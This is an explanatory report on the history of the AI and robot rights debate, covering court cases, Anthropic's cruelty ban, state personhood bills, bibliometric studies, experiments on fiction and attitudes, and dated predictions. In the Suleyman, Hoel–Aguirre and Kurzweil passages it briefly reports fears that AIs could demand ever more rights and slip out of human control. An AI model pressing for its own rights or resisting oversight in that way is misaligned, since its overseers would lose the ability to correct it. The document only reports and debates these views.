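In court, people have sought rights over what machines produce rather than rights for the machines themselves. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in a picture, naming his program, the "Creativity Machine", as its author and claiming the copyright himself as the program's owner. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025 because American copyright law requires a human author. The court mentioned Data from *Star Trek* as an example of a far more capable creative machine and left it to Congress to deal with such machines if they are ever built.

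### Anthropic's rule against cruelty

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude chatbots, announced in April 2025 that it would study the possible welfare of its models. In August it let some versions of Claude end conversations in which users were persistently abusive. ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude's Well-Being* reported that the company was "highly uncertain" about Claude's moral status and did not claim that Claude was sentient. Anthropic wanted to take precautions that required few resources in case the model could be harmed.

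Louvois reasoned similarly in the hearing over Data, when she compared the consequences of two possible mistakes without deciding whether he was conscious. This reasoning works best for small precautions. Ending an abusive conversation has almost no downside, so even a slight chance that the abuse hurts the model could justify it. The same chance would not so easily justify an expensive measure, such as never retiring an old model.

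In late September 2026 an anonymous programmer built what people called an "AI torture chamber". El Mostrador's *Por qué creer que la IA tiene conciencia y sentimientos* (2026), a Spanish version of a BBC feature, explains that the programmer took a mathematical pattern linked to descriptions of pain and applied it to chatbots, which then wrote about unbearable anguish. Some people called the experiment evil because the suffering might be real, and others called those people delusional. The programmer seems to have attempted something similar to what Dr Gall did when he gave Čapek's robots pain nerves. But strengthening such a pattern would make a model write more about pain whether or not it felt anything.

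On 8 October Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, noted that the company tightened its rules on elections at the same time. The ban took effect on 12 November, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*, and the company said it would enforce the ban mainly by letting Claude end conversations. Users could still be rude in frustration, write dark fiction or test the model. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* included a joke about Elvis Presley rather than robots.

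TechRadar's *Anthropic bans ‘needless abusive or cruel behavior’ towards Claude* reported that the ban was the only rule protecting the AI in a section of the policy about self-harm, bullying and violence. Some users suspected that Anthropic really wanted politer conversations to train its models on, though TechRadar knew of no hard evidence for this.

The ban is a term in Anthropic's agreement with its customers, which the company can delete, and it does not make Claude a legal person. But it is closer to a robot right than the good treatment Fabry offered the robots in *R.U.R.*, because Fabry cared only about damaged stock, while Anthropic gives the model's own possible welfare as a reason. The rule protects Claude only if Claude can suffer, and Anthropic says it cannot answer that question.

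### The argument over conscious chatbots

In an essay on 16 September, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had argued that Anthropic was training Claude to think that it might be conscious and have rights, and that people might then be unable to control it. The Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026) explains how he thought this would happen: Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution" that treats its consciousness as an open question, Claude then writes about its inner life, and millions of users read the results.

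He has a good point about evidence. If a company trains a model on a document about its possible feelings, what the model later writes about its feelings is very weak evidence of whether it has any. His claim about control is more speculative. El Mostrador reports that some experts expect the reverse, that an AI with a moral compass based on its own possible consciousness would be safer. Nobody seems to have tested the two predictions against each other.

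Suleyman also had a commercial motive. The Los Angeles Times' *Can AI bots become conscious?* (2026) pointed out that Microsoft was a competitor of Anthropic and one of its biggest customers, and that Suleyman wanted to stop paying Anthropic. This motive is a reason to check his argument carefully, but not to reject it.

On 1 November he wrote that "a surprising number of people" on the social network X thought AI rights deserved serious attention. He added that if consciousness began to emerge in training, he would call on everyone to stop developing AI until they could design the consciousness out. Bryson had likewise concluded in 2010 that nobody should build machines to which people would owe something.

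Mor Naaman, who teaches information science at Cornell Tech, agreed with his colleague Pasquale that the dispute was really about law. In *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, Naaman and Pasquale (2026) called concern about AI consciousness a proxy for a larger campaign for moral and legal protection. They argued that no test could settle whether an AI was conscious, because someone would always have to interpret the result. Putnam had made much the same point in 1964 and concluded that people would have to decide, but Naaman and Pasquale thought the danger lay in making that decision.

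That autumn, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, known for asking what it is like to be a bat, also dismissed the idea of conscious chatbots. Sandle (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence conscious?*, contrasted Nagel's view with those of two other thinkers who found the ethics more complicated.

Fiction came up in the debate again when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. *Anthropic wants us to be kind to our chatbots. This raises questions* (2026), a column in The Irish Times, suggested that if AI became conscious, buying the shares might one day look like slave trading. The newspaper illustrated it with a photograph of Data. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Dublin, told the columnist that he used "The Measure of a Man" in his workshops on AI law. He thought that a conscious AI locked in a box might be a slave, but that no present system was one. He called it "bonkers"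 to urge people to be kind to chatbots and asked, "Like, can I be cruel to my toaster?" Marc Bernstein had brought up toasters in the same way at the BINA48 trial.

### American states say no

In 2022, before Lemoine's claim became public, Idaho's legislature ruled out personhood for artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota and Utah passed similar laws in the next two years. Campaigners elsewhere had won legal rights for rivers, and the legislators were probably thinking at least as much about those as about computers. Christopher Stone had also discussed trees and computers together in an article, but he did so because he thought both might deserve a hearing.

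By 2026 the sponsors of such bills were talking about chatbots and lawsuits. In January, Public Radio Tulsa reported on a bill from Cody Maynard, a Republican who said AI should have no more rights than a hammer (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). He had heard of people trying to marry AI companions, and he wanted to prevent a company from blaming a car crash on the software driving the car.

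Mike Moon, a Missouri state senator, sponsored a bill that would declare AI "nonsentient" and bar it from owning property, marrying or managing a company. An AI's owner or user would be responsible for any harm it caused. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) describes a hearing in March at which the state's chamber of commerce objected that unclear definitions would lead to lawsuits and drive away investment. The word "nonsentient" adds nothing to the bill's practical parts, because a legislature can decide whether an AI may own a house but cannot make it incapable of feeling by passing a law.

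Denying AI legal personhood also does less to assign blame than the sponsors suggest. No American state treated AI as a person to begin with, so nobody could sue it or send it to prison. A company could still argue that its employees had been careful and the system had acted on its own. According to The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), California has barred that defence since 1 January 2026 for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, though the rule has some exclusions. Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, reported a Kentucky legislator's similar plan to stop people from escaping punishment because they had used AI to commit a crime.

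New Jersey's bill A5607, introduced on 5 October 2026, would treat chatbots as consumer products, not people. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, explains that a company could be liable for an injury even if it had taken all reasonable care. The bill is based on a model written by consumer groups. It would keep chatbots under product liability, the first legal approach to robots that Lehman-Wilzig considered in 1981. He went on to consider treating robots like animals or slaves, and then holding them responsible for their own actions.

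New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on 28 October that restricts what companion chatbots may tell children. Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) quotes its ban on anything that could make a child believe the chatbot "is human, alive, or experiences human emotions". From 1 January 2027, the state's attorney general will be able to sue companies that break the law, Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reported. The law protects children from manipulation and does not address whether a chatbot could have emotions, but if one ever did, its maker would have to prevent it from telling a child.

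### A company with nobody in it

An AI might also acquire legal powers without anyone deciding that it deserves them. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, report that Delaware, where many American companies have their legal home, is exploring a kind of limited company that an AI agent would run by itself. The company would be the legal person, but with no human in it, the AI would in practice own property and sign contracts. Solum had imagined a similar step in 1992, in which a person setting up a trust names a program as trustee to save the fee a human trustee would charge. Moon's bill in Missouri would block such a company by forbidding an AI to manage one.

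The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, oppose both routes to personhood. They argue that rights like those of humans belong to a conscious being that lasts over time, and that present AI systems are probably not conscious because of how engineers build them. They add that even a conscious system might not be one lasting being, because AI systems increasingly work as swarms. If a thousand copies of a model carry out a task and then shut down, it is unclear whether a court would be dealing with one person, a thousand or none.

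AIs can be copied, so if they had the vote, anyone with enough computers could create a majority. This is a strong argument against letting them vote, but a weaker one against forbidding cruelty to them, because even a being that exists for only an hour can suffer. Hoel and Aguirre fear that almost any right would lead to others until humans lost power. They call this result a "rights monster". Laws against cruelty to animals suggest that it is not inevitable, since they have existed for two centuries without leading to votes for animals. Unlike animals, however, chatbots can produce any number of arguments for giving them more rights.

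They recommend that a human should control every AI system and that courts should be able to read the reasons for its decisions. They also want engineers to choose designs with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. On 2 December 2026, the day their paper came out, Hoel (2026) wrote in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that a substantial push for AI personhood would come soon from individuals, companies and the AIs themselves.

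## Why the debate grew when it did

Scholarly publishing on robot rights began to grow rapidly some time between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s. The British paper did not reach the newspapers until December 2006, so its headlines can't have started the rise. In his history of the field, Harris considers other explanations, including better technology, a few influential authors, and the growth of academic publishing as a whole. He finds some support for each, but none is enough by itself. Science fiction, the explanation that critics of the subject like best, fits the timing badly because stories about robots and freedom were eighty years old by then.

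### What the growth curve counts

In *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), Harris and Anthis measured the debate's growth. In August and September 2020 they searched four academic databases and Google Scholar for phrases such as "robot rights", "moral patient" and "suffering subroutines". They screened 2,692 results, many of them duplicates, and kept 294. They left out newspaper articles, blog posts and works that mentioned the subject only briefly.

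Researchers in the United States and Britain produced about half of the 294 items. The lead author was a philosopher or ethicist for 82 items, a lawyer for 49 and a computer scientist for 30. Only four had a lead author from robotics, so most of the growth came from outside that field.

The curve steepens over time, which means that scholars' yearly number of papers rose. The steepening matters because the curve shows a running total, which would have climbed even if that number had stayed the same. The search found recent work more easily than old work. Its oldest item is the Hawaii planners' article of 1988, so it missed earlier work by Lehman-Wilzig, Willick and Freitas. Adding these few works would hardly change the shape of the curve.

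A more serious problem is that the search depended on particular phrases. It missed Bryson's "Robots Should Be Slaves", which other works had cited 183 times, because she used different words. An author who wrote about computers as persons in the 1980s might have called the same subject robot rights in 2010. Some of the apparent growth could therefore come from more authors using the same terms, though probably not most of it.

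### The headlines came too late

For his history, Harris obtained the full text of 270 of the 294 publications and searched them for names, titles and events. These are some of his results:

| Search term | Publications containing it | Share of the 270 |
|---|---|---|
| "Science fiction" | 101 | 37.4% |
| Asimov | 71 | 26.3% |
| "European Parliament" | 30 | 11.1% |
| Sophia | 30 | 11.1% |
| "Star Trek" | 23 | 8.5% |
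| R.U.R. | 19 | 7.0% |
| "American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots" | 7 | 2.6% |
| "Robot ethics charter" | 6 | 2.2% |
| "Horizon Scanning" | 5 | 1.9% |

Few academic publications mention the events of 2006 and 2007. More publications mention Pete Remine's humorous website than mention the Korean charter or, in this search, the British paper. Harris adds that a news story should cause a brief burst of papers, not a rise that continues for years.

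The figure for the British paper is too low, though probably not by much, because a search for "Horizon Scanning" would miss some references to it. Harris and Anthis, for example, call it a paper "commissioned by the U.K. Office of Science". Even specialists like them seem to have learned about it from the news. They cite the BBC and write that the paper argued that robots "could be granted rights within 50 years", which is stronger than anything the consultants wrote about calls for rights.

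The figures for 2017 probably understate the effect of that year's events. An article from 2012 could not mention Sophia, the robot that became a Saudi citizen in 2017, so the share among articles that could have mentioned it must be higher than 11.1%. But nobody checked the results by hand, and a search for "Sophia" may have matched authors of that name or the journal *Philosophia*.

A few scholars did respond directly to news events. Bennett and Daly wrote their 2020 article to address questions that the European Parliament's legal affairs committee had raised. Gunkel says that BioCentre organised its 2008 symposium in direct response to the British paper, but Harris points out that he gives no source for this. The organisers' introduction also quoted Bill Gates, so his views on robots may have helped prompt the symposium.

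Some academics were writing about how robots should be treated before the headlines appeared. Steve Torrance, one of the symposium's speakers, had asked at an American conference on machine ethics in 2005 whether the Universal Declaration of Human Rights should one day cover humanoid robots. Peter Asaro argued in a journal article that robot ethics should include how people treat robots, and Brian Duffy discussed in another what happens when people see a machine as having moral rights. Their articles came out in the same month as the British paper, in the volume in which Veruggio and Operto defined roboethics, so both must have finished writing before the headlines appeared.

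The news events therefore do little to explain why academic interest began, but they better explain some of its later growth. Lawyers could analyse the official proposal for electronic personality, and everyone could use Sophia as an example. The British paper gave scholars much less to work with because it was two pages long and made no proposals.

### Did better robots cause it?

Authors in this field often begin by observing that robots and computers are becoming more numerous, more capable and more involved in people's lives. Harris takes this seriously as an explanation for the debate's growth but finds the timing doesn't match. Computing power had been growing exponentially for decades before papers on the subject began to multiply. The number of industrial robots that factories installed grew only linearly in the 2010s, when the papers were multiplying fastest.

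People came to ask what they owe to robots because of the ones they met at home or on television. Industrial robots are the wrong ones to count, since hardly anyone asks this about a welding arm in a factory. The home robots arrived around the time the debate grew, with AIBO in 1999 and the Roomba in 2002.

A product could even have led to research. Friedman, Kahn and Hagman studied messages from owners of AIBO, a toy dog, using categories based on a trial batch. Harris suggests that they may have included moral standing because the owners were already discussing it and the researchers could not ignore it. If he is right, the owners raised the question of AIBO's moral standing before the researchers did.

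This explanation doesn't fit everyone who took up the subject. In 1999 the philosopher Luciano Floridi argued that anything that consists of information has at least a minimal moral claim, which would cover a database as well as a robot. He presented his theory as an extension of environmental ethics, and the six works he cited were all about the ethics of computing. The spread of computers and the internet is a more plausible influence on him than a robot dog. Lawyers such as Karnow had also been thinking about software rather than physical robots.

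In a footnote, Harris mentions that one graph, of American government spending on AI contracts from 2001 to 2020, does resemble the growth in papers. This is weak evidence because he found the graph in a report full of them, and one was likely to have a similar shape by chance.

### More papers about everything

Scholars publish more papers on almost every subject than they used to, so a rise in papers on robot rights may need no special explanation. Harris cites an analysis by Fire and Guestrin, who found that the number of academic papers grew exponentially throughout the twentieth century and into the twenty-first. Given that growth, it is less surprising that somebody eventually wrote about robot rights at length, since the question had long come up in passing in several related subjects, including animal ethics and artificial consciousness.

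The growth of academic publishing explains the timing less well. Publishing was also growing quickly in 1965, the year after Putnam wrote about the civil rights of robots, but few others took up the subject.

Harris also counted Google Scholar results for each year from 1990, searching for the word "robot" and, as a crude stand-in for all publications, the letter "e". Between 1994 and 2000, results for "robot" rose by about 74%, slightly less than the 86% rise for "e". Between 2000 and 2006, results for "robot" rose by 166%, compared with 23% for "e". The share of scholarly writing that mentioned robots therefore more than doubled around the time papers on robot rights began to multiply.

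This suggests that the debate over robot rights grew partly because research on robots grew. More people were studying how humans and robots interact, and some of them noticed people kicking the robots. The figures are rough, though, because Google only estimates its totals. Its results for "e" fall by more than half between 2006 and 2018, when academic publishing did not shrink. The figures also don't match Zhang and colleagues' count of peer-reviewed AI papers, which Harris cites. That count grew exponentially in the 2010s but not in the 2000s. Robotics and AI are different fields, but they overlap enough that the mismatch is a reason for caution.

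### Authors who had not read one another

A few writers' names appear often in the later literature. Floridi's appears in 30.0% of the publications, Gunkel's in 28.5%, Nick Bostrom's in 26.6% and Coeckelbergh's in 24.6%. Harris excluded each writer's own works from these counts. For example, a search for "Gunkel" found 87 publications, 14 of which Gunkel had written or co-written.

These writers may have made the subject respectable, but they were not influential early enough to start the rise. Gunkel's first article on the subject appeared in 2006 and Coeckelbergh's best-known one in 2010. Floridi started in 1999, but five of his main works on the theory averaged only 15 citations a year in their first five years. Bartneck's papers on robot abuse had few citations until about 2013.

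It is also unclear why the early writers began when they did. Between 1999 and 2006 people in several fields took up the subject, mostly without citing one another. Floridi came to it from computer ethics, Friedman's team from the design of computer systems, and Bartneck from research on machines that show emotion. Other researchers held a workshop on the abuse of computers in Rome in 2005 and a follow-up in Montreal the next year. Harris takes this independence as a sign that something was affecting all of them at once, and he considers the spread of technology a plausible cause.

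He infers independence from citations, which are an imperfect guide. Coeckelbergh and Johnny Søraker developed similar theories about relationships with machines while working in the same philosophy department at the University of Twente. Neither cited the other, but it would be strange if they had never discussed the subject. Scholars have reason to present an idea as new, and to cite famous works that did not influence them to reassure editors that the subject is respectable.

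### What they had all seen

These scattered writers also had science fiction in common. Those who had never heard of Lehman-Wilzig had probably heard of Asimov. According to Harris, Gunkel's 2006 article referred to little earlier writing on what people might owe machines, apart from science fiction and an essay by J. Storrs Hall. In 2004, Bartneck published a paper on robots in fiction, a year before his team asked volunteers to give electric shocks to a real robot.

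Fiction may therefore explain how the same idea occurred separately to people who did not read one another's journals. But fiction alone doesn't explain why it occurred to so many of them after 1999, because the stories were already available. People had been performing *R.U.R.* since the 1920s, "The Bicentennial Man" appeared in 1976, and Data's hearing aired in 1989.

The debate may have grown because fiction changed, with *A.I.*, "The Second Renaissance" and *I, Robot* all appearing between 2001 and 2004. Harris's counts can't test this, because he did not search for *A.I.*, and his search for "Asimov" doesn't separate the film *I, Robot* from Asimov's stories. *Ex Machina* appears in 17 publications, but the film came out in 2014, long after the growth began, and some of the 17 may only have used the phrase "deus ex machina".

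The phrase "science fiction" appears in 37.4% of the publications. The word "animals" appears in about twice as many (80.0%), and "conscious" appears in 65.2%. Some works that never use the phrase "science fiction" still discuss *Star Trek* or *Frankenstein*, so the share that mentions fiction of some kind is higher than 37.4%.

A mention doesn't show that a story influenced anyone. An author who got the idea from a colleague may open with Čapek because readers enjoy it. Another may mention fiction to complain about it. In 2017 Floridi dismissed the debate over robots' legal status with the words "We need less science fiction and more philosophy", and an academic article containing that sentence would have counted as a mention. Citations of Asimov are especially poor evidence of influence, because many authors cite him for the Three Laws, which give robots duties but no rights. Harris judged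 that *Star Wars*, *Star Trek* and *The Terminator* usually served only as familiar examples of machines.

The searches also missed relevant material. Harris searched for "Bladerunner", although the film's title is two words, and found it in only four publications. The underlying collection came from searches in English, so it leaves out most of what Japanese and Korean scholars wrote in their own languages and can't show whether *Astro Boy* mattered to them as much as Asimov mattered to Americans.

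The counts are most useful for ruling out strong claims. If the British paper had created the field, more than five of the 270 publications should have named the programme that produced the paper. If the field were only an offshoot of science fiction, its members would not mention animals so much more often than they mention science fiction. Harris suggests interviewing the early authors, which would be a better way to find out what had influenced them.

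### What newspaper readers saw

Academic and public interest in a topic do not always rise together. *Public and scholarly interest in social robots* (Mishra, Bharti and colleagues, 2025) measured them separately, using Google searches for the public and a count of academic publications for scholars. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of robot rights, so the evidence about public interest is indirect.

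The longest series, from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016), covers AI in general. It draws on more than three million articles that The New York Times published between 1986 and 2016. Fast and Horvitz extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three people online to read each one and rate how relevant it was to AI, how optimistic it was, and which hopes and fears it expressed.

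Coverage of AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995, and began to rise steeply only in late 2009. The robot rights headlines of 2006 and 2007 came before this rise, so they were not a side effect of it. Fast and Horvitz are unsure what caused the rise, but they mention progress with neural networks (programs that learn from examples) and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California. Horvitz, who had helped to lead that meeting, was not a neutral judge of its importance.

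The newspaper's subject labels also show what journalists associated with AI at different times. The link with science fiction was strongest in the early 1990s, a decade before the robot rights debate reached the general press. Between 2000 and 2004, the labels most closely tied to AI included "vacuum cleaners", "dolls", "drones" and "military vehicles". Two AI articles were enough for a label to be included, so the first two may reflect only a few pieces about the Roomba and robotic toys. The labels still suggest that readers in those years encountered robots more often as products than as fictional characters.

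These figures give little direct evidence about robot rights. Fast and Horvitz tracked eight hopes and seven fears, from better healthcare to losing control of machines, and none of them concerned what people might owe a machine. Their ethical category covered AI that lacks moral reasoning. Even the fear of losing control, a much more familiar subject, came up only 231 times in thirty years. An article on robot rights would have counted towards the total for AI, but nobody could identify it from the figures. The figures also come from an American newspaper, which is an imperfect guide to a story that broke in London.

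Online searches would be a more direct measure. Brookings' *Views of AI, robots, and automation based on internet search data* explains that searches show what interests people and how that interest changes. They can also reveal attitudes that people hide from pollsters, such as an unwillingness to vote for a black president. But someone who searches for "robot rights" might be a supporter, an opponent or a student writing an essay. Google's public search data also begins in 2004, so it can't show whether interest was already rising when AIBO went on sale.

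Slashdot readers discussed BINA48's mock trial and Soskis's article at length. The length of those discussions is a cruder measure of interest, because a joke in the first reply can double it, but the two discussions show that many people who followed technology were willing to argue about the subject well before the British paper.

Gunkel, the scholar most closely associated with the phrase, thought that wider public interest came much later. In 2020 he wrote on his publisher's website that, judging from a series of recent articles, this would be the year when robot rights "captures the public's interest". He presumably did not think the headlines of 2006 or Sophia's citizenship had already done so. He had a book on the subject to promote, which may explain his optimism, but the next big public argument did not come until 2022 and was about a chatbot.

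The public debate therefore seems to have come in short bursts around events that journalists could put in a headline, while the academic debate grew more steadily. This is why the British paper appears often in newspaper archives but rarely in academic articles.

### Does fiction change what people think of robots?

Fiction could have made people more ready to join the debate, though it may not explain the debate's timing. Psychologists have tested whether stories affect how people see robots, but most measured liking or fear instead of support for rights.

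Martina Mara and Markus Appel ran one of the few experiments with a real robot. In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), they describe how 75 people met Telenoid, a humanlike robot. Beforehand, some read a short story, some a leaflet of facts and some nothing. According to OnFiction (2015), an online magazine about the psychology of fiction, the people who had read the story found Telenoid more appealing and tended to find the meeting less eerie than the other two groups did.

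Since the leaflet did not have the same effect, the benefit probably came from the story and not just from knowing what to expect. But the story was about Telenoid itself, so the result doesn't show that reading Asimov makes people friendlier to robots in general. It also has little to do with rights, since someone can find a robot charming and still think that its owner may throw it away.

Feature films can have a similar effect. In another experiment, people who had watched a film with a humanoid robot in a main role understood such robots more clearly than people who had watched a different film. Those with a clearer understanding also tended to associate robots more closely with themselves. Thinking about robots differently in this way is not the same as holding a view about what people owe them.

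S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues surveyed 379 older adults in the mid-2010s about the robots they remembered from films. Those who could recall more robots were less anxious about robots, and those who remembered humanlike or sympathetic ones also had more positive attitudes. The survey measured anxiety and willingness to use a robot, not support for rights. It also can't show whether the films shaped these attitudes, because people who already like robots may watch more films about them and remember them better.

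In 2020, Jaime Banks looked for a deeper influence by asking people which robot characters they could recall, what they thought real robots were like, and how they judged an actual robot. The characters they recalled had little connection with their ideas of what robots are or how they work. But people who felt sympathy for robots in films tended to judge the real robot more warmly. This seems plausible, since a film like *WALL-E* might make viewers fond of small robots without teaching them how robots work. The finding is again about liking robots, and the connection could run in either direction.

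Fiction can also turn people against machines. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter used a survey experiment to study American opinions of autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. The connection was stronger when the survey reminded them of popular culture before asking for their opinion, but the reminders did not change opinion on their own. The survey measured support for a policy, which is closer to politics than eeriness is, but wanting to ban robot soldiers to protect people doesn't show what someone thinks the robots deserve.

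Support for rights seems to depend more on whether people think a robot can feel. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) reviews several experiments on this. Lee and colleagues found that people gave robots more moral consideration after reading that the robots could feel. Nijssen and colleagues found that people were less willing to sacrifice a robot in a moral dilemma if its description gave it emotions. Both experiments measured something close to a belief that robots have moral claims. Eyssel and colleagues measured only liking, and found that people felt closer to a robot that reacted emotionally. Gray and Wegner found that people can also find a machine creepy if it seems to have emotions. A film like *A.I.*, whose robot plainly has feelings, might therefore make some viewers more protective of robots and others more uneasy.

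The experiment in *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (2025) comes closer to testing what a film might do. Its videos affected whether participants believed robots could have conscious minds. Those who came to believe it were more interested in a robot companion and more comfortable with the idea of shops and restaurants staffed by robots. They were also more likely to choose a pro-robot organisation to receive a donation, even though they saw conscious robots as a greater threat to what makes humans special.

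The donation is the result most relevant to demand for robot rights because it involves acting for a cause, though an organisation can favour robots because it wants more of them in shops. The result supports the idea that a story influences viewers in two steps. It first persuades them that robots could have minds, and that belief then makes them more sympathetic. The experiment is good evidence for the second step, but the first may be harder for an ordinary film to achieve, since viewers can accept that David suffers in the story without changing their minds about real machines.

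People also respond to arguments that don't draw on fiction. In a study that Harris and Anthis summarise, Lima and colleagues gave some participants information in favour of robot rights, such as examples of nonhuman entities that already have legal personhood. These participants became more willing to grant moral consideration to machines. This is one of the few results that bear directly on rights, and the information resembled Solum's legal arguments more than Spielberg's films.

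Surveys don't show clearly how much support existed. Across five papers, Harris and Anthis found that agreement with statements in favour of future moral consideration for machines ranged from 9.4% to 70%. The highest figure came from a 2005 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, which asked about robots that think and feel like humans and pose no threat to them. The association was behind the Transhumanist Declaration, so its members can't represent the public.

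None of the experiments on fiction tested whether a story makes people want rights for robots, which is the most important question here. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) includes a suitable questionnaire. It measures how far people agree with statements such as "Physically damaging robots/AIs without their consent is wrong", and separately measures their sense of threat and their support for banning advanced AI. Researchers could show *A.I.* to one group and a film without robots to another, then give both groups the questionnaire. They would need to repeat it a few weeks later, because a viewer who has just watched David beg for his life may feel differently by then.

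## How the predictions have fared

Most people who expected robots to gain rights gave no date. Hilary Putnam warned in 1964 that the civil rights of robots might become a problem "much faster than any of us now expect", as Harris quotes him, and 62 years later it is hard to say whether he was right. Marshal Willick, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence: Some Legal Approaches and Implications* (AI Magazine, 1983), thought a movement to free computers could succeed quickly, but Harris reports no deadline from him. A few writers did name years, some of which had passed by December 2026.

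### Who predicted what, and by when

McNally and Inayatullah, the two planners in the Hawaii courts, gave the clearest date. In *The rights of robots*, published in the journal *Futures* in 1988, they wanted to convince readers of a "strong possibility" that robots would have rights within 25 to 50 years, or between 2013 and 2038. They added that they were not asking for robots to have the same rights as humans.

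Ray Kurzweil's dates are harder to establish. According to a Slashdot review of his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he expected reports of computers passing the Turing test by the second decade of the 21st century, and expected the rights of machine intelligence to become a public policy issue. It isn't clear that the same date applies to both. In *It's a question of morality*, a short essay for *Time*, Kurzweil also predicted, without giving a date, that once an AI convinces people that it has the experiences it claims to have, AIs "will demand rights" and people will be "inclined to grant them".

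The dates in McGee's 2007 column, 2015 to 2020, were for household robots in South Korea, not robot rights. Bioethics Today's *A code of ethics for robots* describes the column as arguing for a code on how to treat a Roomba, which would also protect its owner "for the day when it wakes up". Also in 2007, David Levy, the chess master who wrote about love and sex with robots, told reporters that Massachusetts would be the first place to legalise marriage with robots, around 2050.

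*Rights for robots?* reports that Alan Winfield, the main sceptic, first dismissed the prospect of robot rights within 20 to 25 years. He then extended the period to 20 to 50 years on his blog and called the likelihood "so small as to be negligible".

| Author and year | Prediction | Condition | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willick (1983) | Courts will recognise computers as persons | Computers come to match human abilities | None |
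| McNally and Inayatullah (1988) | A "strong possibility" that robots will have rights | People see robots as rational, and robot rights strengthen the capitalist system | 2013 to 2038 |
| Kurzweil (1999), as reviewed on Slashdot | Machine rights become a public policy issue | None stated | Probably the 2010s |
| Kurzweil, in *Time* | AIs demand rights and people are inclined to agree | AIs convince people that they have feelings | None |
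| British government paper (2006) | "Calls may be made" for robots to have human rights | AI arrives and comes into wide use, or robots copy and improve themselves | 2027 to 2056 or later |
| Winfield (2007) | A negligible chance that robots will have human rights | None | 2027 to 2057 |
| Korean ministry, in McGee (2007) | A robot in every South Korean household | None | 2015 to 2020 |
| Levy (2007) | Massachusetts legalises marriage with robots | None stated | About 2050 |

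A single real grant of rights to a robot before 2038 would prove the Hawaii planners right and Winfield wrong. Without one, the planners' prediction will fail in 2038, but Winfield's can't be confirmed until 2057.

An open window still provides some evidence. Suppose that someone who read the planners' article in 1988 gave them a 60% chance of being right, and spread that chance evenly over the 25 years from 2013. About 14 of those years have now passed without a grant, which leaves 11/25 of the original 60%, or 26.4%. The reader had also given 40% to there being no grant by 2038. The chance that the planners are right is now

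26.4 / (26.4 + 40) ≈ 40%.

A reader who had expected any grant to come in the 2030s would have much less reason to change their mind.

The next table scores the predictions as of December 2026. "No claim" means that the author did not predict anything under that heading.

| Author | Capability | Demand | Grant | Desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willick | Partly right | Right, but slow to arrive | None after 43 years | Claimed, no date can test it |
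| McNally and Inayatullah | Partly right | Right | None yet, open until 2038 | Claimed, no date can test it |
| Kurzweil | Human level by 2029, still open | Right | None yet, no deadline | No claim |
| British paper | A condition, not a prediction | Right, and early | No claim | No claim |
| Winfield | Too pessimistic about AI, less so about robots | No claim | Right so far | Open to it in principle |
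| Korean ministry, in McGee | Wrong | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| Levy | No dated claim scored here | No dated claim scored here | None yet, open until about 2050 | Argued for separately |

### The calls came early

The British paper's forecast period begins in 2027, but people had already begun to call for AI rights. Blake Lemoine did so for a Google chatbot in 2022, and Michael Samadi's group was campaigning by 2025. Chatbots are certainly in wide use, but whether they meet the paper's condition depends on what "artificial intelligence is achieved" means. The calls followed as the consultants had suggested if chatbots count as artificial intelligence, and came without it being achieved if they don't. Either way, the consultants' likelihood rating of one star out of three looks too low.

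This prediction was easy to get right, though, because it didn't specify how many people would have to call for rights or how seriously. Pete Remine's website might have fulfilled it in 1999 if he hadn't been joking. The phrase "human rights" makes it slightly harder to fulfill, since some people who worry about chatbots only want to stop users from tormenting the chatbots.

Kurzweil's forecast for the 2010s was more specific and fairly accurate. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy had passed Turing's test by fooling a third of the judges. Many computer scientists rejected the claim, but Kurzweil had predicted only that people would report a pass. In 2017 the European Parliament made the legal status of machines a policy issue by asking about electronic personality, though its members were thinking mainly of liability.

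Kurzweil predicted in *Time* that machines would demand rights and that people would be inclined to grant them, if people were convinced that the machines had feelings. Chatbots have already produced demands for rights, but people have shown little inclination to grant them. That doesn't refute Kurzweil, because most people are not yet convinced that chatbots feel anything.

McNally and Inayatullah also described how a demand for rights might succeed. They borrowed a model from Neal Milner, who had studied campaigns for the rights of women, children and disabled people. In the first stage, advocates present the group as rational. They then develop an ideology to justify its rights, and the institutions that control the group begin to change. Supporters and lawyers form networks. Lawyers become available to the group, then routinely available, and finally the government represents the group's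 interests.

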